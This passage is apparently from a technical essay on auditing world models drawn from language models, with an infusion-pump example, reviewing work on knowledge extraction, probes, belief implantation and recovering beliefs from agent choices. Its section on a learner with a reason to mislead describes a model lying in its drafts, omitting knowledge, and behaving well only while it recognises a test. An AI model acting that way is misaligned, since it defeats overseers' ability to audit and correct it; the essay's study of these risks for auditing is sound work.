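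Examples can only include things the model has terms for. If the pump ontology has no class for changing a syringe, no example will show a patient receiving a sudden extra dose during a syringe change. Examples of what the model allows also reveal only rules that are too weak. To find rules that are too strong, reviewers need to see real events that the model forbids, such as a hospital record of a syringe pump delivering insulin.

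### Recording who approved a rule and where it came from

The record of approvals in the 2022 plan would help people find parts that no one has looked at and trace a bad decision to the person who made it. It couldn't show how carefully anyone read the parts they approved. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, and such a record would list each of these as reviewed.

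*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing the reviewers' understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work at an AI company and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. If a quarter of the pieces of work would fail, auditing 17 chosen at random would give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure.

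The proposal is for AI research, but it would suit explicit models just as well. A hospital could ask the pharmacist who approved a dosing rule to explain when it applies and what would make it fail. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to be more careful if they know they may be audited this way, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly.

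A provenance display shows where a statement came from. GPTKB 2.0 shows the candidates for each merge, the prompt behind each merged name, and the paths by which the program reached a fact. These records trace a fact back only as far as the language model. A draft based on pump manuals can link each rule to a page, but the reviewer still has to check that the page supports the rule.

What reviewers see beside a statement can change their verdict. The full results from Hu and colleagues show how far hiding the subject's description shifted the automatic judge of GPTKB 2.0:

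| Verdict | With description | Without description |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Plausible | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Implausible | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| False | 0.5% | 7.7% |

In a sample of 1,000 triples, that is the difference between 5 judged false and 77. The graph did not change, and many of the 77 were probably true statements about a person or place that the judge had misidentified.

The judge in this test was a language model, but people face the same difficulty. A pharmacist who sees "Pump 12, maximum rate, 5" can't judge the limit unless the screen also shows the drug and unit, such as "morphine, milligrams per hour". But if the pump holds fentanyl, that label makes a dangerous limit look reasonable. Anyone who reports an explicit model's accuracy should therefore also report what the reviewers could see.

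### What ARIA wants from human review

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now has a separate line of work on how people and AI systems can write and review formal models together. It reflects the view in Ammann's 2026 thesis that trust will come to depend on specifications and assumptions. AI systems can search for a proof by any method because a small, trusted program checks the result, so a bad search only wastes time. No such program can check whether the specification sets the right requirements. If the safe limit for a patient is 5 milligrams an hour and the specification sets it at 10, a flawless proof will certify a dangerous pump controller.

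Ammann wants tools that help at several stages. While people and AI systems are writing a model, the tools should let them move between informal descriptions, diagrams and formal text. They should also help people express knowledge that is partial or hard to put into words, which was Feigenbaum's problem with his lung physiologist. During auditing, they should reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and point people to the decisions that most need their attention. Once a system is running, monitors should report observations that don't fit the model. Monitoring could catch some of the mistakes reviewers missed, if there are signs of them before someone is injured.

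The aim is for a small team to steer, audit and trust the work of a much larger group of AI agents. Planting errors in a draft is one way to measure whether the team can do this. Suppose a hospital plants 20 errors in a draft pump ontology, some by deleting correct rules, and the reviewers find 14 of them along with 35 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the draft had about 50 real errors and about 15 are left. The true number left is probably higher, because a language model's mistakes tend to look plausible and because the planted errors can't include missing rules that nobody has thought of.

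## Testing whether the draft matches what the language model knows

A nurse who can judge whether a rule about pumps is true still can't tell whether the language model that wrote the rule follows it. Anyone who wants to predict the model's behavior needs to know which statements it follows when it answers questions, makes predictions and acts.

### Four kinds of statement

A statement in the draft can be true or false, and the language model may or may not have learned it. How to handle each case depends on what the draft is for.

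| Case | Example from a draft about pumps | In the hospital's version | In the record of the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and held | "A syringe pump is an infusion pump" | Keep | Keep |
| True but not held | "A pump serves at most one patient", copied from a manual by a model that still plans for shared pumps | Keep | Remove |
| False but held | "A pump can serve two patients", which the model also follows when it plans | Correct | Keep |
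| False and not held | "Pump 12's maker was founded in 1962", which the model made up to fill space | Remove | Remove |

When a reviewer corrects a false statement that the model learned, as the nurse did with the shared-pump rule, the draft becomes more accurate but less faithful to what the model learned. One document can therefore serve both purposes only if it records corrections separately. The simplest way is to leave the model's line in place and attach the correction, with the reviewer's name and reason. Software can then produce either the original or the corrected version. The list of corrections also shows which mistakes the model is likely to make on the ward.

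Automatic repair causes the same problem, but it is harder to notice. NeOn-GPT prompts the language model to remove contradictions from its draft. But a learner may hold contradictory beliefs, and a faithful record would include them. Such a record has to store each statement as something the model asserted rather than as an axiom, because any statement follows from contradictory axioms.

Accuracy checks can't distinguish between the first two rows of the table. For example, the share of true triples in GPTKB 2.0 doesn't show how many of them GPT-5.1 would act on. Measuring faithfulness requires other tests, and the easiest is to rerun the extraction.

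### Repeating the extraction

If a model invents a statement to fill space, it will probably invent a different one next time. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) repeated GPTKB's crawl on three topics small enough to finish: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of large German companies. Each topic had ten standard runs, all with GPT-4.1-mini, English prompts and a temperature of 0, the setting for the least random output. For Babylon, the paper also varied the starting entity, temperature, prompt language and model.

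| What varied | Finished | Average entities | Overlap in exact names | Entities matched by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Babylon) | 10 of 10 runs | 1,670 | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| Nothing (*The Big Bang Theory*) | 10 of 10 runs | 163 | 0.41 | 61.3% |
| Nothing (DAX 40) | 10 of 10 runs | 274 | 0.51 | 69.0% |
| Starting entity | 10 of 10 runs | 1,683 | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Temperature of 1 | 10 of 10 runs | 1,706 | 0.32 | 57.2% |
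| Prompt language | 7 of 10 languages | 3,896 | 0.01 | 21.8% |
| Model | 3 of 6 models | 1,122 | 0.27 | 49.7% |

All 30 standard runs finished, each within about three hours. They were the first to show that such a crawl can run out of things to ask about, since Hu and colleagues had cut off their large runs before they finished. Changing the starting entity made almost no difference, which supports Hu and colleagues' argument that their choice to start from Vannevar Bush hardly matters.

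The contents varied much more than the totals. In two runs on Babylon, about a third of the entities matched exactly and 58 percent matched by meaning, but the two figures are calculated differently. The one-third figure is the number of entities in both lists divided by the number in either. For example, two lists of 1,670 names with 835 in common score 835 / 2,505, or one third, although half of each list is in the other. The 58 percent is a share of each list. Measured that way, the exact overlap is about half, so allowing for different wording raises it only to 58 percent.

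Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the extracted knowledge is "consistent but variably expressed". But their comparison of two Babylon runs suggests that most of the variation is in the content rather than the wording. Of 1,060 entities in one run with no exact match in the other, only 152 had a close match in meaning. The threshold for a close match was strict, so the count may have missed some paraphrases, but most of the other 908 entities probably weren't paraphrases.

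Many entities were missing because one omitted triple can stop the crawl from reaching all the entities it would have led to. Runs produced between 14 and 40 exact triples about King Hammurabi, and the longest list contained all of the shortest. Only two of the ten runs had any triples about the Celestial Bull. Absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a belief. Well-known entities were more stable across runs. A match by meaning appeared in another run for 72 percent of the most popular quarter, compared with 49 percent of entities not in Wikidata.

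The researchers stopped the Italian, German and French runs after 96 hours, before they had finished. These runs kept producing slight variations on existing names, such as "government of Elam" and then "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". The Turkish run finished with 412 entities, while the unfinished Italian run had 11,759. GPT-4.1-mini uses the same weights for every prompt language, so at most one of these lists can be close to a full account of its knowledge of Babylon.

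Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and the European model Teuken also did not finish. Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 entities when its runs were stopped, including invented Wikidata identifiers and Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. Teuken kept adding the syllable "mu" to a king's name and treating each version as a new entity. An auditor who counted triples would have credited Llama 4 Scout with over 200 times as much knowledge of Babylon as GPT-4.1-mini.

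Combining runs made the results more stable. When Giordano and Razniewski kept only the entities that appeared in all three runs of a group, 75 percent of them had a match by meaning in another group's list. But these lists had only 564 to 689 entities, so this filter removed more than half of the content. For the graphs they published, they kept every triple that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. The paid runs cost about $80 in total. Repeating GPTKB v1.5 ten times would cost over $140,000, and each of the large GPTKB releases comes from a single run.

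Giordano and Razniewski deliberately did not check whether the facts were true. This suits a test of faithfulness, because a false statement that appears in all ten runs is a good candidate for a false belief. But it could also be a stock phrase that the model produces whenever it is asked for triples and does not use in other tasks.

### The missing spouses

Another way to test a statement is to check whether the language model's other answers agree with what follows from it. If GPT-4.1 answers that A is married to B, it should also answer that B is married to A. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages that GPTKB v1.5 records in only one direction and prompted GPT-4.1 for the missing direction. It returned the expected name 9 percent of the time, a wrong answer 78 percent of the time, and nothing 13 percent of the time. They conclude that the model "cannot judge relation symmetry".

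That conclusion is too strong, because the prompt tested whether GPT-4.1 could produce a name. Someone who knows that a film director is married to an architect may be unable to name the director when given the architect's name, but still understand that marriage works in both directions. A test of symmetry would tell the model that A is married to B and ask whether B is married to A.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They asked 13 models, including GPT-4.1, ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as stored if the model can usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. It counts as known only if the model can also answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, a model may have stored the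 fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band when asked who played its first gig there.

By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its stored facts when asked in the direction of the original text and 74 percent when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. When models trained to write out intermediate steps did so before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they had otherwise failed to recall. For GPT-5, this cut the gap between the two directions from 9 percentage points to 2.

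These results suggest that GPT-4.1 had stored many of the missing spouse links but failed to recall them during the extraction. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that using reinforcement learning to reward a model for its own rare correct answers made it give those answers reliably, without teaching it new facts. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

However, some of the 100 original triples were probably false, since about a quarter of the triples in v1.5 did not pass as true. If GPT-4.1 invented A's marriage to B, it has no stored link to recall when asked about B. It might have named B's real spouse and been marked wrong. Calderon and colleagues also used carefully filtered facts from Wikipedia, whereas GPTKB includes many obscure people.

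A multiple-choice test on the same 100 marriages, with four names per question, would help settle the matter. Guessing would give about 25 correct answers, so a score near 25 would cast doubt on the original triples. A score near 90 would mean the extraction had missed knowledge the model has.

How the learner will be used determines whether a faithful draft should include a fact that the model can recognise but not recall. A system that answers immediately won't have access to the fact, while an agent that thinks for several minutes may find it. The draft could therefore record whether each statement was recalled directly, recalled after thinking, or only recognised.

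The same kind of test works for probabilities. Suppose a language model puts the chance of a blocked line at 20 percent. It also estimates that half of the lines use old tubing, and that the chance is 30 percent with old tubing and 20 percent with new. The last three figures imply an overall chance of 25 percent (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2), which contradicts the first estimate. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran such checks on medical questions and found that language models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical model. But the models whose stated probabilities best matched their decisions were not necessarily the most consistent, so a model can fail this test and still act on the probabilities it reports.

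### Looking for knowledge inside the model

The tests so far rely on what the model writes. Researchers with access to its weights can also train a probe, a small program that predicts something from the numbers the model computes while processing text. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used probes to test whether models encode facts that they fail to output.

For each question, they collected up to 1,000 different answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured how well various scores ranked the answers:

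K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

Gekhman and colleagues used three scores based on the model's output: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. A fourth, internal score came from a probe. They say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal score ranks answers clearly better than every score based on output.

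One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, was far more likely to write "BMW" than anything else. The question has two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones in the example, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of generating an answer ranked the correct one higher in only three of the eight pairs. The "True" score did so in five and the probe in all eight.

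They tested Gemma and two models of similar size, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, K was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best output score. A gap of that size would result, for example, if the probe ranked 70 percent of the pairs correctly and the output score ranked 50 percent. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. For about 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

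No number of crawls would find those answers. They also fall outside the table of four cases, which covers only statements in the draft. A draft can leave out much of what the learner knows even if the learner holds every statement in it.

A probe could give misleading results by learning the facts from its own training examples. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the test facts out of the training data. They also trained the probe mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, so the model probably contained the relevant information. But people still choose the probe's labels, so it may detect a distinction that matters to them but that the model does not use. The probe also only ranks answers that someone supplies.

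The probe's ranking is more informative than its classification of each answer as right or wrong. In the Volvo example, it gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5 percent chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8 percent. It ranked all six answers perfectly, but a 50 percent cutoff would have rejected all of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that much hidden knowledge consists of stored facts that a better prompt would bring out. Gekhman and colleagues tested small models and used only one wording of each question, so other wordings might have narrowed the gap. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this test on GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.1, because their weights are not public.

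A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, had to navigate a small maze with a locked door and a key. Before the model began to reason, probes could tell with 100 percent accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open, in situations the probes had not been trained on. The model still made poor moves. In three cases where it walked into a wall, it correctly reported, when asked separately, that its chosen direction was blocked. A pump controller with the same problem could correctly report that Pump 12 is in use and then assign it to another patient.

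### Predicting the learner's behaviour

A faithful draft should help people predict what the learner will do on tasks that played no part in writing it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this for the explanations that models give of their own answers. A second model predicts how the first will respond to altered versions of a question, with and without its explanation:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

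The same formula works for an explicit model. If an observer correctly predicts 70 of a language model's 100 decisions about pumps, and 85 after reading its draft ontology, the gain is 15 points.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's explanations help others predict its behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that they do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes, and found that the models' ordinary explanations helped none of five predictors, from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the models to explain themselves better helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. A detailed ontology could mislead a good observer in the same way.

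The choice of tasks probably matters a great deal. An observer who knows that a pump serves one patient will already expect a competent model to act accordingly, so a true statement in the draft adds little. The draft is most useful where the model has learned something false. A good test would therefore compare how well the original draft and the nurse's corrected version predict the model's behavior on tasks where their predictions differ. With six patients and five pumps, for example, the original predicts that the model will share a pump between patients, and the corrected version predicts that it will request another. If the corrected version predicts the model's behavior better, the model never learned the false rule or no longer uses it.

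For simple yes-or-no decisions, strong models now do quite well on tests of this kind. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models about 500 cases in each of three fields: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts. Some asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder then summarised a model's belief about each case as a single number z and modelled its decisions as

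logit P(yes) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The stronger the belief, the likelier the model is to decide "yes", and the switch comes at a threshold set by α and β.

An observer who worked out z from some of the answers could predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two fields and applied it to the third. A single stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive benefit of all the answers together. With weak models, the predictions were much worse, and presenting the same choice as a bet could change the answer. This is good evidence that a capable model's written probabilities can describe how it decides, at least for one uncertain fact and one decision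 at a time, but an ontology has thousands of statements that an agent might combine over hours of work.

Yamin and colleagues tested whether models' decisions reflect information missing from their stated probabilities. They reasoned that if a stated probability included all of a model's information about a patient's diagnosis, its decision would not help predict the diagnosis any further. They tested two settings of GPT-5, along with DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on four medical tasks, and the decisions added some information in all 16 combinations. Using the decision along with the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of about 5 or 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and 15 percent for Llama.

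A draft made in advance will also miss beliefs that an agent forms while it works, which can differ between copies of the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in those probabilities depended on which reasoning came before.

A written world model can predict one kind of behaviour very well and fail on another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had not seen. Newton's laws would have been an excellent description of its predictions. The researchers then trained the network further on a few examples of the force on each planet. A system that had learned Newton's laws should quickly learn to predict these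 forces, because force is central to those laws. The network predicted them poorly, and the law of gravity its predictions implied made no sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

Newton's laws are true, but this network had not learned them, and comparing the laws only with the orbits it predicted would have hidden that. Vafa and colleagues therefore recommend giving a system many small new tasks and checking whether it treats situations alike when they are the same in the written model and differently when they are not. In the pump example, a pump's brand shouldn't affect the language model's answer about whether the pump is free, but a connected patient should. Their orbit network was small and specially trained, so the result doesn't show that large language models fail to learn physics.

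### Changing a belief on purpose

Researchers can also change what a model believes and see whether its behaviour changes as the draft predicts. This is harder than only predicting behaviour, but it can show whether a belief causes the behaviour or just accompanies it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed ways of doing this. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. Their most successful method trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, in which the false fact was true. They then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. For the cake fact, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

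The training usually changed these answers too. Most of the implanted beliefs also persisted after the model was warned that it had been trained on something false, and after it debated a second model that argued against them. Edits aimed at the parts of the network associated with a fact worked much less well, often changing one answer but not related ones. Instructing the model to believe the fact changed its behaviour on the tasks, but the belief tended to collapse when challenged.

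The same method could test a draft which implies that the one-patient rule affects how the language model assigns pumps, orders equipment and responds to alarms. Researchers could implant the false fact that patients can safely share a pump in a copy of the model, then check whether all three behaviours change. If only the copy's answer to a direct question changed, the draft would be wrong about what the rule does in the model. Researchers could also implant several false facts and then run a crawl like GPTKB's. The share of those facts that appeared in the graph would measure its faithfulness against a known answer, which is rarely possible.

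Some claims can't be marked simply as "held" or "not held", because the model uses them in some situations and rejects them in others. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, Llama used the false law to solve physics problems. But it could identify the law as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. A draft with a single entry for gravity would be wrong about one of these situations, so an accurate draft would have to record when the model uses the false law and when it rejects it.

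In the maze experiment, when Okcu and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, its choice of move followed the new text. Editing the model's internal activity, including information that probes could read easily, had only a limited effect. The model may still use that information, since the edits may have missed the activity that affects its choice. Either way, finding a belief with a probe isn't enough to know how to change what the model does.

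### A learner with a reason to mislead

Everything so far assumes that the language model isn't trying to hide anything. A model could give false answers on purpose if true ones would put it at a disadvantage, for example by making it less likely to be deployed. It could pass the repetition test by giving the same false answer every time, even without remembering earlier runs, because the same model with the same incentive would tend to produce the same answer.

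A language model that lies in its draft could pass a test of logical consequences by working out what would follow from the lie. If it is better at logic than its auditors, it might produce a more consistent ontology when lying than when honest, since honest beliefs can conflict. The easiest way to mislead is to leave something out. If a language model knew a way to silence a pump's alarm and omitted it from every draft, the drafts would agree and a reasoner would find no contradiction.

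A probe has the advantage of not relying on the model's answers, but it can also be wrong. Slocum and colleagues tested ordinary truth probes, trained on simple true and false statements. The probes classified most of the implanted facts as true, even when the researchers had only instructed the model to believe them. The model abandoned these instructed beliefs when challenged. Stricter probes, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues also warn that a model may represent a statement unusually without disbelieving it.

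It is harder for a model to deceive people about a belief if they also watch what it does. It would have to act as though the lie were true in every task they might use, and give up any advantage from what it really knows. But Yamin and colleagues point out that their comparison of reports and decisions would not expose a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver, which could adjust both. A model that recognised a test could avoid acting on the hidden belief until the test was over. The tasks therefore have to look like ordinary work, and some should be ones the model would do better by using what it might be hiding.

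## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

An agent's choices are evidence of what it believes. For example, a pump controller that always flushes a blocked drug line before calling a nurse acts as though flushing usually works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) formalises this kind of inference in a theorem. Earlier methods computed a plan from a world model and a goal, or inferred an agent's goal from its behaviour and a world model. Richens and colleagues recover the world model from the agent's behaviour and goals.

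### The setting

The environment has a finite list of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P(s′ | s, a), and these probabilities make up the world model. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some series of actions.

A goal is a chain of steps, such as reaching a state or taking an action, each due now, next or eventually. A goal can also offer alternative chains. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest chain.

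The agent can be imperfect. If the best possible policy (rule for choosing actions) achieves a goal with probability q, the agent must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)q, for every goal up to depth n. If δ = 0.1 and the best policy succeeds 60 percent of the time, the agent must succeed at least 54 percent of the time. The agent's design and training don't matter, and the investigator doesn't need access to its weights. The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random.

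### Finding a probability of 0.7

Suppose that flushing a blocked line clears it 70 percent of the time, and an investigator wants to recover this figure from the controller's choices. The investigator gives the controller a goal with two alternatives:

- Press the blue button, then flush a blocked line ten times, clearing it at most k times.
- Press the green button, then flush a blocked line ten times, clearing it more than k times.

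The controller can't influence whether a flush works, so its best chance of success depends only on which button it presses and the unknown probability. The investigator repeats the offer for each k from 0 to 10 and records which button the controller presses.

| k | Chance of success with blue | Chance of success with green | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Green |
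| 7 | 62% | 38% | Blue |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Blue |

A perfect controller switches to blue at k = 7, the median number of successes in ten flushes. The algorithm subtracts a half from k and divides by the number of flushes, which gives an estimate of 0.65. The controller would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.64 and 0.74, so ten flushes can't give a more precise estimate. With 100 flushes, it would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695.

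A less competent controller can switch early or late when the odds are close. With δ = 0.5, it could press either button at k = 6 and k = 7, because each succeeds at least half as often as the other. The estimate could then be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. But the controller couldn't press blue at k = 5, where blue succeeds far less than half as often as green.

### How the error shrinks

For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the theorem guarantees that

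|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each flush adds two steps to the goal (reaching a blocked line and flushing it, then getting the required result), and the button press adds one. Ten flushes therefore make a goal of depth 21. For p = 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

| Flushes | Depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
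| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Halving the error bound requires goals about four times as long. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy (δ = 0.9) needs goals about ten times as long as those a perfect agent needs for the same bound. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, as the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and a term proportional to 1/n.

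Rare events can still go unnoticed. Suppose each flush has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting the line. Given a choice between "no bursts" and "at least one burst", even a perfect controller would choose "no bursts" until the goal required about 700 flushes. On shorter goals, its choices would be the same as if bursts were impossible, so they wouldn't reveal the kind of event an auditor of a safety model would care most about.

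Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve on the next step, its policy puts no limits on the probabilities. Such an agent has to identify which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. For example, a controller that only has to clear the line with its next action can choose correctly by ranking flushing above waiting, whether flushing works 70 percent of the time or 20.

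### Twenty states and five actions

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. In this version, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. In the pump example, the chance of clearing the line ten times in a row is 2.8 percent, and the chance of failing three times in a row is 2.7 percent. A perfect controller would therefore choose one or two failures over ten successes, but not three. This gives an estimate of 0.72 for the chance that a single attempt clears the line.

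The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps in the environment, with ten agents for each number of steps. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of the settings.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

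At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The method still worked well for agents that performed well on average, which is encouraging because real agents also fail at some tasks. However, each test agent had learned an explicit world model and used it to plan. The experiment is a fair test of the extraction because the algorithm used only the agents' choices, but it is not evidence that agents built without a world model acquire one.

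Longer goals soon stopped reducing the error, probably because the agents' own models were imperfect. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations typically gives an error of about 0.03, close to the lowest error in the table. The algorithm seems to have recovered what the agents had learned, including their mistakes.

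The main theorem is about accuracy, because an agent that succeeds in the real environment must have the real probabilities roughly right. Richens and colleagues also give a version that bears on faithfulness, for an agent that is competent only by the standards of its own world model. The same algorithm recovers that model with the same error bound. A controller that wrongly believed flushing works 90 percent of the time would switch to blue at k = 9, which would reveal the false belief.

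### Agents that choose at random or can't see everything

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem in February 2026 with funding from ARIA. When an agent chooses partly at random, the investigator looks for the point where the more likely choice changes. This works only if δ is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin every time would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing. With m attempts, the new bound is

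|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L / m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = log(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)).

For p = 0.7, 100 flushes and δ = 0.1, allowing random choices raises the largest possible error from 0.048 to 0.074.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals work for agents that don't choose at random. These goals, like those in the experiments, offer only a run of successes or a run of failures, whereas "at most six successes in ten flushes" requires the agent to handle 848 different sequences of success and failure. With the simpler goals, the error shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n, faster than under the original bound.

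The extension to partial observation is harder to interpret. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls counterintuitive. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. After pressing a button, the controller can act at random until it has flushed enough blocked lines, and it could achieve the goal without ever detecting that it has done so. Only the first press requires knowledge of the probability. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, and everything looked the same, its choices would reveal nothing about the probabilities. The result is therefore weak support for using the method on a hospital controller, which works from sensor readings and has to act in time.

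*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes a more practical approach, in which the agent bets on what it will observe. A simple bet on whether an alarm will sound reveals only whether the agent considers an alarm more likely than not. To get a probability, the investigator offers a choice between betting on the alarm and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances running from 5 to 95 percent in 10-point steps. An agent that puts the alarm at 70 percent would prefer the alarm bet to the seven lotteries up to 65 percent, giving an estimate of seven out of ten, or 0.7. The agent has to do well only on average across the bets. Nayebi points out, however, that no such theorem can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

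### Probabilities but not concepts

In all of these results, the investigator already has a list of states and actions and can state goals in those terms. Suppose the list has one state called "blocked", but the controller distinguishes partial blockages from complete ones. Flushing clears partial blockages 90 percent of the time and complete ones 30 percent of the time. If two-thirds of blockages are partial, flushing works 70 percent of the time overall. The investigator could recover that figure without learning that the controller distinguishes the two kinds. The method therefore recovers probabilities but not the controller's concepts, and ontology identification remains unsolved.

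The number of queries also grows quickly with the number of states. With 20 states and five actions, there are 2,000 transition probabilities. Finding each switching point among 100 attempts takes about seven choices, or about 14,000 in total. A ward described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states and, with ten actions, about 10¹⁹ transitions, although most are impossible. An auditor would have to select the few that a safety rule depends on.

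Watching an agent do its normal job cannot replace testing it on these special goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much a policy that is optimal for a single reward reveals about its environment. To someone who starts with no knowledge of the environment, the policy reveals a number of bits equal to the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while describing the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. They also consider the goals in the original theorem unnatural, and few hospitals would in fact want a controller to seek out blocked lines.

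Even a complete record of behaviour in one environment may not predict behaviour in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also matters. They construct two internal models that fit all the observations equally well but disagree about patients taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. In one model, the first treatment works 20 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. In the other, the figures are 80 and 40 percent, so the AI would make the opposite choice. Observing the AI in more environments would narrow the range of possible models.

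The original method has a similar gap, because it recovers how one state leads to the next but not which parts of a state cause which others. An auditor who knew every transition probability could still be unable to predict what the agent would do if those parts began to affect each other differently.

The agent also has to answer as it would act. Suppose the controller knows that flushing works 70 percent of the time but chooses so as to appear to believe 50 percent. It would have to press blue at k = 5 and k = 6, which would lower its chance of success from 85 to 15 percent at k = 5 and from 65 to 35 percent at k = 6. This matters if it must carry out the goal, but has no effect on it if the investigator only records the first press. An honest language model could also give a misleading answer if it knows the 70 percent figure but miscalculates the odds for ten flushes. Richens and colleagues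 acknowledge that their method can miss knowledge that an agent has but uses badly, and that a probe might find it.

### What this could add to an audit

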